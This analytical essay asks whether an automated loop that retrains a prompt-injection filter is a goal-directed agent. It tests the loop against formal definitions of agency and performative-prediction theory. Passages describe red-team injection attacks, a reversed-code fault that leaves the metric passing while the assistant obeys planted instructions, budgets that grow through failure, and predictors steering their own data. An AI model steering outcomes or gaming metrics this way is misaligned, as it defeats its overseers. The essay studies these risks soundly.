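Suppose a chess club plays a long game by post and assigns every move to a different member, who sees only the current position and a note of facts such as whether castling is still legal. Each move is a bounded task, in which the member thinks for ten minutes, picks a move and goes home. If the members are strong players, the club may sacrifice a bishop on move 20 and win a queen on move 26, long after the person who gave up the bishop has left. The moves work together toward a win because each member, despite working for only ten minutes, picks the move with the best chance of winning the whole game.

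Suppose the members are instead told to finish their own move with as much material as possible. The players and the time limit stay the same, but the club will now take every pawn that an opponent offers as bait. Bounded work can serve either a distant objective or a near one, which is why Drexler asks for bounds on the objective as well. A reader of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* saw no great difference between asking a system once which action would maximize something and asking again whenever the situation changes. The club that plays to win supports this view if its members judge positions well. Weaker players would play worse by taking turns, since one might begin an attack that the next failed to recognize.

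A shared record could let people who never meet carry out a plan together. Suppose the guards at a warehouse each work a single night, never meet, and share only a logbook. One writes that somebody tried the north window at two o'clock, just after the patrol, so the next night's guard patrols at different times. So far, the logbook has only made each guard better informed. Then a guard writes that the north gate should stay unlocked for three nights, and that whoever is on duty on the fourth should wait behind it. The others comply, and they catch the burglar. Each guard carried out only one part of a plan that took several nights.

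This is the best of the three cases for the objector, but the guards are people, which makes the relay look more like an agent. They understand what a trap is for and would abandon it if the owner emptied the warehouse. If simple machines followed the same logbook, most people would credit the plan to whoever wrote the logbook.

### What one round hands to the next

Whether the filter loop resembles the lamp, the chess club or the guards depends on what each weekly round leaves for the next round to use.

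The filter's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, need not carry over from week to week. The operator can start each week from the same base model and train it on the whole collection of pages, or continue from last week's filter to save computing time. Either way, the weights encode skill at classifying pages but no intentions about next month, and if a fault erased them, the operator could train a replacement from the stored data. They therefore don't support the objection. A filter that learned new attacks as it met them would give it some support. Ngo argued that a system able to pick up new tasks as quickly as people do would not need retraining and would no longer look like a service. If the filter were such a system, the retraining rounds would end, removing the main reason to deny that a single system persists and adapts.

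The attack library grows by 300 entries a week. It is like the guards' logbook when they record only what happened. The library explains much of the loop's steady success, because without it the filter would have to relearn old attacks. But a record of past attacks contains no decision about future rounds, and it would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender. This kind of growing memory makes a loop more effective, but it doesn't make the loop an agent.

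The metric matters more because it sets the loop's lasting aim. It currently works like the rule for the lamp, because it compares this week's filter with this week's attempts. If the operator replaced it with the expected attack rate over the coming year, and the loop had some way to predict how attackers respond, each round would become like a move in the chess game. The loop might then accept a slightly worse filter now in exchange for a lower attack rate later. Companies have commercial reasons to extend their metrics in this way. Gwern cites YouTube, which went from predicting the next video to a system that considered the later effects of its recommendations. Its lead author called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. A metric that is kept from round to round therefore supports the objection only if it covers results beyond the current round.

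The budget normally counts against the objection, because the operator grants 5,000 attempts and some machine time each week, and the loop stops without them. Suppose instead that a rule raises the number of attempts by 20 percent after every failed week. After five failures, the red team has about 12,400. The loop now gains resources by failing, although no part of it has sought them. It would start to look like the resource-seeking that people fear only if something in the loop chose filters for their effect on next week's budget. Arize's *Continual learning for AI agents and LLM systems*, a software vendor's guide from 2026, advises developers to automate narrow changes with clear metrics more readily than spending controls or model weights. An operator who followed this advice would leave the budget to people, and might also hesitate to automate weekly retraining.

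Plans are the strongest support for the objection, and in the filter case it is people who hold them. For example, the team agrees in March to restrict what the assistant may do after reading an untrusted page. In June, an engineer remembers this and rejects a new filter that would interfere with the plan. The choice in one round then depends on what someone intends for a later round, as it did in the warehouse. The software in the invented loop passes no plans from one round to the next, so the objection succeeds there only if the loop includes its staff.

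Other loops may give software a larger share. Sanchez (2026), in *When agents improve agents*, describes one that runs until it meets its goal, keeps a memory of its runs and grades itself with a judge that it has calibrated. Against opponents who adapt, it would never meet such a goal for long. A memory that held only results would be another attack library. But if it held unfinished plans that later runs carried out, the objection would apply to the software itself, even if every run had a deadline. An operator could try to find out which it held by erasing it partway through. Either loss would make later runs less effective, but losing a plan would also leave some earlier steps without a purpose.

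## How definitions of goal-directedness classify the loop

According to the objection's last premise, anything that keeps a standing aim, selects changes by their effect on that aim and can never stop selecting is a goal-directed agent. Whether that is true depends on what "goal-directed" means. Philosophers and AI researchers have offered definitions precise enough to apply to the invented company's loop, but these definitions lead to different classifications. Under some of them, even the filter is arguably goal-directed.

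The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same three things. The first is the filter alone, which is one released version with fixed weights. The second is the pipeline without people, which consists of the scripts, the red team and the training program, with another program doing the labelling and the two thresholds determining each release. The third is the pipeline with people, which adds the labellers, the engineers and the person who signs off.

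### Feedback and return to a target

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which a system uses signals about how far it is from its goal to correct what it does next. A thermostat meets this requirement because it compares the room's temperature with the setting and switches the heater on or off.

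The filter alone doesn't qualify as goal-directed, because it returns a score and receives no signal about whether a page it let through did any harm. The pipeline qualifies, with or without people, because the 300 successful attempts measure its error and the training program uses them to reduce that error.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this account counts things as purposeful that nobody would say have purposes, and that it excludes clear cases of purpose. People sometimes look for things that don't exist, and those things can't send signals. An engineer who spends a week looking for a gap in the filter because of a user's mistaken report is acting with a purpose, even though there is no gap to guide her. If Taylor is right, the fact that the pipeline meets this definition does little to show that it is goal-directed.

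In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel kept the idea of correction but set a stricter condition. On his definition, a system in some state G is goal-directed toward G if, over some range, a change in one part that would by itself end G causes compensating changes in other parts. For example, sweating and shivering help keep the body at its normal temperature.

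A ball in a bowl also seems to meet this condition, because it rolls back to the bottom when pushed up the side. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring the parts to be independent, meaning that any combination of their states is possible at a given moment. The ball fails because its position on the side of the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back. In the filter loop, a new trick can meet a good or bad version of the filter on Monday morning, and only the week's work adapts the filter to the trick. The filter alone compensates for nothing, but the pipeline without people therefore counts as goal-directed toward an attack rate below 2 percent, though only over the range of tricks that retraining can handle. Adding the staff widens that range.

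*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations, from any point in a broad "basin" of starting points and despite disturbances on the way. The definition does not include Nagel's independence condition, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts. For the loop, the targets are the situations in which fewer than 2 percent of attempts succeed, and the basin contains every situation from which the loop returns to them. The scripts' basin contains only the situations that retraining can fix. The staff can recover from worse ones, for instance by redesigning the filter. The filter alone has almost no basin, because it cannot recover once attackers find a way around it.

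Meeting this definition supports the objection less than it seems to, because Flint treats optimizing systems as a wider class than goal-directed agents, though a narrower one than AI services. The definition also doesn't settle where the agent is, as *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out. The attack rate depends on the attackers as much as on the filter, so the system that moves toward the target includes them. Flint suggests a further property, that someone can redirect the system toward a new target, which here would mean changing the 2 percent in the settings file to 1 percent. But Kenton and colleagues reply that intervening almost anywhere changes the outcome. Halving the red team's budget, for example, would change it too.

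### Whether talk of goals improves prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached goal-directedness from the observer's point of view. An observer can predict a system from its physical make-up, which he called the physical stance, or treat it as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) write that the intentional stance applies only if it improves our predictions beyond what the physical stance provides.

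Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They collect two sets of hypotheses about a system. A device hypothesis states directly which output follows which input. An agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best available actions for reaching it. Each set, averaged over its members, gives some probability to the behaviour that the observer has seen. If M_d is the probability from the devices, M_g is the probability from the agents, and the observer starts from even odds, then

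P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses predicted each move from the previous one and from what was in front of the triangle. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent hypotheses by roughly 940 to 1. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the odds strongly favoured the device hypotheses. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because few simple rules would have got it there at all.

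In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned back and went to a different one. The comparison favored the device explanation when the agent hypotheses allowed only a single goal, but strongly favored the agent explanation when they allowed a change of goal. Similarly, if a loop's operator spends six months reducing attacks and the next six reducing false alarms, the operator may seem to pursue one goal poorly or two goals well.

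The device and agent hypotheses about the filter loop predict different behavior after five weeks of failed retraining. Suppose the device hypothesis is that the loop retrains every week, and under it the observer assigns a 95 percent chance to another retraining. The agent hypothesis is that the loop does whatever lowers the attack rate. Since retraining has just failed five times, under this hypothesis the observer assigns only a 20 percent chance to another retraining and 80 percent to something new. Without staff, the scripts retrain, which is 4.75 times as likely if the loop is a device. If staff are involved, they redesign the filter, which is 16 times as likely if the loop is an agent. Starting from even odds, the observer arrives at a 17 percent probability of agency for the pipeline without people and 94 percent for the pipeline with them.

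A more detailed device hypothesis could explain the loop's behavior as well as the agent hypothesis does. If the company's manual says to redesign the filter after five failures, a script could follow that rule without any goal. Orseau and colleagues penalize the added length. In the most general version of their method, every extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its starting weight. One fallback rule adds little length, but a list of rules covering everything the engineers might do when something unexpected goes wrong would be far longer than the goal, which takes a single line.

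The filter alone is a close call. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. This network can play well without searching ahead, yet a mechanical description of it consists mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. The filter is also a huge list of numbers, but it can be described equally briefly with a goal ("it wants to keep attacks out") or without one ("it flags pages that contain hidden instructions"). Dennett's own borderline case, the thermostat, is similar because a rule and a goal describe it about equally simply. An observer can't predict which attacks the filter will miss from either short description and needs the weights to do so.

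Some researchers doubt that such comparisons can divide systems into agents and non-agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) belongs to a programme on "as-if" agency, which studies what it means to treat a system as an agent without claiming that it truly is one. It reports that the formal conditions for treating a system as if it updated beliefs by the rules of probability are fairly weak. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that one can generally interpret the same system as an agent in many different ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished even in principle. This is not much of a problem for Orseau and colleagues, since they call their probability subjective. But this approach gives little support to an objector who wants the loop to be an agent regardless of anyone's purposes in describing it.

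### Whether the system would respond to different consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

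Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slid the wrong way with probability 0.75, a mouse that had learned this would head left and still get the cheese 70 percent of the time.

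To test for such a response, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal graph in two layers. The lower layer contains events, such as the mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The upper layer contains a mechanism for each event, which determines how the event depends on its causes. The slipperiness of the ice and the rule the mouse follows are both mechanisms. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second. The rule belongs to an agent if it has an incoming arrow from the mechanism of an outcome, and that arrow disappears when the move no longer affects anything. The second condition excludes rules that respond to a change for no purpose. The graph also separates what the mouse cares about from what only helps it get there. Its position only helps it get the cheese, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no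 longer affected whether it got the cheese.

For the filter with retraining frozen, the lower layer has three events: the page arrives, the filter returns a verdict, and the assistant does or doesn't obey a planted instruction. Arrows run from the page to the verdict, and from both to the assistant's behaviour. The mechanisms above them are the habits of the people who write pages, the filter's weights, and the code that acts on verdicts. If an engineer reversed that code, so that it blocked pages the filter labels harmless and admitted those it labels attacks, the frozen filter's weights and verdicts would stay the same. Changing the attackers' habits wouldn't change the weights either. No arrow leads from another mechanism to the weights, so the graph contains no agent.

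Retraining adds an arrow from the first mechanism to the second, because the weights change within a week when attackers change their habits. That arrow alone doesn't make the pipeline an agent, because retraining wouldn't respond to the reversed code. The training program compares verdicts with labels, and a page containing an attack has the same label whichever way the code runs. The release gate wouldn't catch the reversal either, because the red team counts an attempt as successful when the filter fails to flag it. The measured attack rate would stay below 2 percent while the assistant obeyed planted instructions. The pipeline without people therefore fails the test with respect to what happens to users.

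The filter and its training program together are an agent by this definition if the graph also includes the training score, which is higher when the filter's verdicts agree with the labels. If someone changed the program to reward disagreement, the next round would produce a filter that called attacks harmless. The filter would not change in this way if its verdicts no longer affected the score. The agent's goal, however, is agreement with the labels.

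Adding people changes the result, because users would report that the assistant had gone wrong and engineers would find the fault. Even if the engineers couldn't repair the code, perhaps because another company supplied it, they could reverse the filter's output to compensate. The filter's rule would then have changed because its verdicts had different consequences for users.

Kenton and colleagues ask whether a thermostat would adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. It wouldn't, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is part of an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't an agent by itself. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get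 much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

An update loop is such a process, which gives the objection its strongest support in any of these definitions. That support has two limits. First, the thermostat's designers do the adapting, so counting the creation process means counting people too. Second, reinforcement learning adapts to consequences because the reward depends on what happens after an action, while the invented training program learns from labels attached beforehand. The operator could change that by running each page through a test copy of the assistant and labelling the page by whether the copy obeyed. If the test copy shared the reversed code, the pipeline could then learn to compensate without anyone's help. Whether an automated loop is an agent in this sense can therefore depend on where its labels come from.

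The paper also describes how to combine many rounds into one graph, using the example of a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward. In a graph of two rounds, the second round's policy depends on the first round's choice and reward. The modeller then removes the first round's events, keeps the arrows that ran through them, and merges the two policies into one. If each round is a week, this turns Drexler's series of bounded jobs into the objector's single pursuit. Both graphs describe the same process. One week's result affects the next week's weights in either case, and merging the weeks changes only how we count them.

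Measuring such a merged mechanism requires many repetitions after learning has settled. Learning may never settle if attackers keep changing tactics, so an operator would probably have to run the test in a simulation with attackers whose tactics are fixed.

The method can also find more than one agent. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" picks actions using reward predictions from a "critic". A detailed graph of this system shows two agents with different goals, and a coarser graph shows one. The red team and the training program, which work toward opposite scores, would likewise be identified as two agents. However, the algorithm merges agents that have the same goal. It labels a person and a robot assisting that person as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error they hope to correct. So if the engineers and the pipeline work toward the same 2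 percent target, a graph that shows one agent isn't good evidence that there is only one.

### A score instead of a yes or no

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. On this account, a decision is more goal-directed the better one can predict it by assuming that it serves some goal.

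To compute it, one needs to know what pursuing the goal would look like at every level of skill. For each level of success that is possible, they take the policy that achieves it while choosing as randomly as it can in every other respect. One then finds the policy in this collection that best predicts the actual behaviour, and subtracts how well pure guessing would have done:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ].

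Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ is a policy from the collection. The sum runs over the system's decisions, d is the option it chose, x is what it could observe, and n is the number of options. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. With natural logarithms, a mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

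Suppose half the pages in a test contain attacks, and the filter handles 98 percent of each kind correctly. Its score for keeping attacks out and letting harmless pages in is 0.60 per page. If it gets only 94 percent right, the score falls to 0.47. The frozen filter is therefore strongly goal-directed by this measure, although it is not an agent under the previous definition. With the reversed code, 98 percent of outcomes are wrong, but the score is still 0.60, because reliably defeating a goal scores the same as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative sign.

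At the level of the weekly rounds, the score depends on how the modeller lists the options. If the scripts can only retrain, they have one option and score zero, because the logarithm of one is zero. But a modeller might list three repairs: retraining, redesigning the filter and restricting the assistant. Suppose that retraining is best in 90 percent of weeks, that one of the others is best in the remaining weeks, and that the two repairs that aren't best in a given week are equally poor. Scripts that always retrain then score about 0.70 out of a possible 1.10, even though they never respond to anything. Staff who pick the best repair every week score the full 1.10.

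MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their measure covers behaviour under ordinary conditions, and two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that scoring the system after deliberately changing its surroundings, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from accidental ones. They also object to the earlier method because its answer for essentially the same causal model depends on whether the modeller has labelled some variables as mechanisms.

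Their experiments suggest some caution about the 2 percent target. In a small grid world with a cliff, they enlarged the goal area from one square to four and measured how goal-directed the best policy was at each size. The score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, staying below 2 percent is weaker evidence that the loop is goal-directed when the attackers are clumsy than when they are skilled.

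A high goal-directedness score for this week's attack rate also doesn't show how far ahead a loop is aiming. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a later target only through an earlier one, the score for the earlier target is at least as high as the score for the later one. Suppose the filter could affect next year's attacks only through this week's. A loop aiming at next year's rate would then score at least as high for this week's rate, and the weekly score couldn't distinguish it from a loop aiming only at this week's rate.

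A later paper with some of the same researchers, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025), instead measures how fully a model uses its abilities on a given task. By that standard, if a company's engineers knew how to redesign the filter but kept retraining it out of habit, the loop would be less goal-directed than its results might suggest.

### Where to draw the boundary

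All these results depend on what the observer includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can't be avoided. It starts from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. It argues that each of these four conditions requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and calls the four choices together a reference frame.

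They illustrate the boundary problem with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The red team raises the same difficulty, since one can treat it as part of the loop or as a hostile environment that the loop trains against. They base their point about the source of action on Kenton and colleagues, who say that finding an agent depends on which variables are in the model. For example, if a modeller leaves out a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself appears as the decision.

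Goals are the hardest of the four to pin down. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were to set 20 degrees, and any behaviour fits a goal under which every outcome is equally good. To rule out such empty goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Observers may also disagree about whether the filter adapts, because it returns different verdicts for different pages but always the same verdict for the same page.

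Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but having to choose a frame doesn't make every choice equally good. They suggest as much themselves when they say that Dennett's view could become a rule for selecting frames by how well they predict or explain. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the observer-dependent view, but observers can still check whose predictions come true.

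Different boundaries around the filter loop give different predictions, and there is usually a best boundary for answering a definite question. Predicting which pages the assistant will see this afternoon requires the filter's weights, and information about the staff adds little. The pipeline is enough to predict whether the attack rate will recover from an ordinary new trick by next week. Predicting whether the assistant will still be safe to use in a year requires including the engineers, because a forecast based on the scripts alone goes wrong as soon as retraining stops working.

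This reply weakens the suspicion that calling the loop an agent is just a manner of speaking. Someone who counts the staff as part of the loop and expects it to find a new method after five failures has made a prediction that could turn out false. The reply doesn't establish a single correct boundary, however, because the best boundary depends on the question.

### The verdicts side by side

| Definition | Filter alone | Pipeline without people | Pipeline with people |
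|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compensation by independent parts | No | Yes, for tricks that retraining can handle | Yes, over a wider range |
| Return to a target set | No | Yes, from a narrow basin | Yes, from a broad basin |
| Agent or device, by prediction | Borderline | Probably a device | Probably an agent |
| Adaptation to changed consequences | No | Yes for the training score, no for harm to users | Yes for both |
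| Graded score in the invented examples | 0.60 of 0.69 per page | 0 or about 0.70 of 1.10 per week, depending on the options listed | Up to 1.10 per week |
| Frame-dependence | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

The definitions classify the loop differently mainly because they involve different disturbances. For feedback and return to a target, the disturbance is a new trick, which retraining can usually handle. In the comparison of agents and devices, the decisive evidence comes when retraining fails, and scripts that only retrain cannot respond to that failure. Kenton and colleagues change the consequences of the filter's verdicts, which doesn't affect the pipeline without people unless its labels depend on those consequences. The graded measure involves no disturbance, which is why a frozen filter can score well on it.

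The pipeline, counted together with the people who run it, does well on every definition that can classify it without a further choice of frame. This is weaker evidence that the loop is itself an agent than it seems, because the engineers would count as agents under the same definitions even if they had never built a pipeline, and none of the definitions distinguishes an agent made up of staff and software from a group of people using tools.

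## Reacting to opponents and planning through them

An operator can keep successful attacks rare by retraining on the previous week's attacks, without predicting what attackers will do next. This reactive retraining fits each new version to the latest attacks as if the new version would not change what opponents do. In anticipatory optimization, the operator chooses a version partly for how it will change opponents' later behaviour. Both approaches may use the same staff, scripts and target, but anticipatory optimization looks much more like the planning people have in mind when they call something an agent.

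Because attackers respond to each filter, Drexler's weekly jobs can lead to different choices than a single long-term planner would make. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, provides a way to calculate the size of the difference.

### Models that change their own data

Economists met the problem first. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted and so turn out wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in the 1950s. As long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published. If a forecast of an empty road would fill it to 60 percent of capacity, and a forecast of a full road would leave it at 10 percent, some forecast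 in between will match the traffic it causes.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that result when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The deployed model's average loss is then

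PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ),

where z is a data point and ℓ is the loss on it. The parameters appear twice, once in the model that makes the predictions and once in the data it has to predict.

Their formal version of reactive retraining is repeated risk minimization. The operator collects the data that the current model θₖ has produced, treats them as fixed, and picks the model that does best on them:

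θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θₖ).

A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data collected under it returns the same model. It is at an optimal point if no other model would have a lower loss once the data had shifted in response to that other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there always support keeping the current model, even when a better one exists.

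### An example with deterrence

Suppose an operator chooses a level of defence effort t between 0 and 1. Attackers send fewer attacks when the defence is stronger, so the attack volume is z = 0.8 − 0.5t. The defence stops a share t of the attacks and costs t²/2, which gives a loss of

z(1 − t) + t²/2.

These numbers are invented. An operator who takes the attack volume z as fixed should increase effort t until a little more would cost as much as the attacks it stopped, which happens at t = z. Before the first round there was no defence and the volume was 0.8, so the operator sets t to 0.8. Many attackers give up and the volume falls to 0.4, so the operator cuts t to 0.4, and the attackers come back.

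| Round | Effort | Loss expected at the previous volume | Volume after release | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.380 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.550 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.399 | 0.525 | 0.388 |
| Stable point | 0.533 | 0.391 | 0.533 | 0.391 |

An operator who accounts for the attackers' response substitutes 0.8 − 0.5t for z before minimizing the loss. The loss becomes 0.8 − 1.3t + t², which has its minimum of 0.378 at t = 0.65. Retraining never settles at this point. It comes fairly close in round 3, when the actual loss is 0.380, but then moves away because that round's attacks seem to require less effort.

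Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The smoothness β limits how strongly the slope of the loss responds to changes in the data or the parameters, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum. Under this condition, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example, ε is 0.5 and both β and γ are 1, so the distance halves every round, from 0.267 to 0.133 to 0.067.

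If the attackers responded twice as strongly, with z = 0.8 − t, the condition would fail. Retraining would set effort to 0.8, then 0, then 0.8 again, without end. Effort of 0.4 would still be stable, but an operator who started elsewhere would never reach it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that penalizing the size of the model's output can stabilize such a loop. Here, adding a penalty of t²/2 would lead the operator to set t = z/2, and effort would go from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.3, and 0.25, approaching 0.267. So an operator can stop a loop from oscillating without considering what attackers will do.

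Real filters rarely satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since the loss of a neural network generally lacks the required curvature. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that repeated risk minimization has nevertheless reached stable points with neural networks. Attackers also change for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as a new language model that writes better injections. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats both sources of change together, and the stable and optimal points then move over time. This is probably the more realistic description of a loop with persistent opponents.

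Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. In the example L is 1, so the bound is 1. That is the whole range of possible effort, so the bound rules nothing out. The actual distance is 0.117. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a worse case, in which methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest loss of all.

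### Whether deterrence marks the step to steering

The slope of the operator's loss has two parts once z depends on t:

(t − z) − 0.5(1 − t).

The first bracket is the balance between the cost of more effort and the attacks it would stop at the present volume. The other term is deterrence, the saving from attacks that the extra effort discourages. At the stable point, t = 0.533, the first bracket is zero, so deterrence is the only reason to add effort. The operator should keep adding it until the two terms cancel at t = 0.65, where each has a magnitude of 0.175.

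Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly split a new model's loss into learning, which is doing well on current data, and steering, which is moving the data to where a lower loss is possible. Going from 0.533 to 0.65 raises the loss at the old attack volume from 0.391 to 0.398. The fall in attack volume then lowers the loss by 0.020, to 0.378.

The steering part measures how much the loop influences its opponents. The operator is steering them in the ordinary sense only if the influence it expected to have affected its choice. In round 2 of the reactive loop, the steering part is large even though nobody chose the change for its effect on the attackers. The operator expects a loss of 0.320 but gets 0.440, because lower effort has brought the attackers back.

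Effort of 0.65 doesn't settle this, since a nervous manager might have picked the number just to have a margin. Suppose the attackers stopped responding and the volume stayed at 0.475. An operator who had chosen 0.65 for deterrence would cut effort to 0.475, because the extra effort would no longer deter anyone, while the nervous manager would keep it at 0.65. Kenton and colleagues use the same sort of test to define an agent.

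Systems whose only task is to predict can also steer what they predict. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias shifts toward the forecast. Such a coin might come up heads 70 percent of the time if the forecaster left it alone. The forecast would be stable at about 77 percent, where it matches the coin's actual bias. But the forecast with the lowest squared error would be 90 percent, which makes heads come up 80 percent of the time. Overstating the chance of heads reduces the forecaster's error because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) acknowledges a similar worry that a model might push people toward behaviour that is easy to classify but not good for them.

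*Performative Power* (2022) argues that how much an operator can gain from steering depends on its power over the population. Suppose a small company faces attackers who mostly care about larger targets, so the volume is 0.8 − 0.05t. The stable effort is then 0.762 and the optimal effort is 0.773, and the losses agree to three decimal places. In this case, a planner and a reactive loop would be almost impossible to tell apart, even if they worked very differently inside.

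### Knowing the response, and waiting for it

Better learning doesn't turn a reactive loop into an anticipatory one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a very broad class of learning methods, those whose average regret shrinks to zero, ends up at stability. Regret is how much worse the learner did than the best fixed choice in hindsight, given the data that arrived. At effort 0.533, the volume is 0.533 every week, and no other fixed effort does better on those data, so the operator has no regret.

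An older paper on opponents who adapt their behaviour, *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), measures regret differently. It compares the learner with the best fixed choice, allowing for how opponents would have responded to that choice. By this measure the operator at 0.533 loses 0.014 every week. The difference between reacting and anticipating thus depends on how opponents would have responded to a different choice, which the operator's record of past attacks doesn't directly show.

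However, Hardt shows that in simple cases two successive updates in the record are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. The operator's first three effort levels were 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing the second change by the first gives 0.2/(−0.4), or −0.5, which is exactly how strongly the attackers respond. With this number the operator could go straight to the stable point. It could also calculate the optimal point, so a log that staff keep for reactive retraining may hold all the information needed for deterrence. Hardt adds that the calculation fails if the environment is also drifting, because the operator can't tell which part of a change the new version caused.

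*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) gives a method that estimates the response and follows both parts of the slope. It reaches the optimal point under certain assumptions about how the data shift. In general, anticipation is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that in a standard model of strategic opponents, no efficient method can find even a choice that small changes wouldn't improve, unless two classes of problems that researchers generally believe to be different are the same. An operator may still anticipate a little, and since the proof is about the worst case, it doesn't rule out good results in ordinary cases.

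In the example so far, attackers respond at once, so the operator needs only one calculation. Suppose instead that they take a week to notice a change. If the operator moves from 0.533 to 0.65, the loss is 0.398 in the first week, 0.007 worse than before, and 0.378 in each later week, 0.014 better. Scoring a job on one week alone would rule out the change, while scoring it on two weeks would favor it. Drexler's chain of weekly jobs and a long-term planner therefore make different choices here. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* observes that minimizing total loss over many rounds amounts to a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for choosing a series of actions in which each affects what comes later.

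So the deterrence term does make a real difference, because with it the choice takes into account how opponents respond. I hesitate to call a single calculation of this kind a plan, but giving something up this week for a response expected next week is close to what people usually mean by one.

### Who moves first

Performative prediction describes how far the data move but not why. The neighbouring field of strategic classification starts from the opponent's motives. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant then changes its features to get a better verdict if the benefit outweighs the effort or expense of changing. The strategic maximum is the best result Jury can get when Contestant responds in its own interest. Perdomo and colleagues show that the classifier achieving this maximum is an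 optimal point in their sense, so a Jury that achieves it is an anticipatory optimizer.

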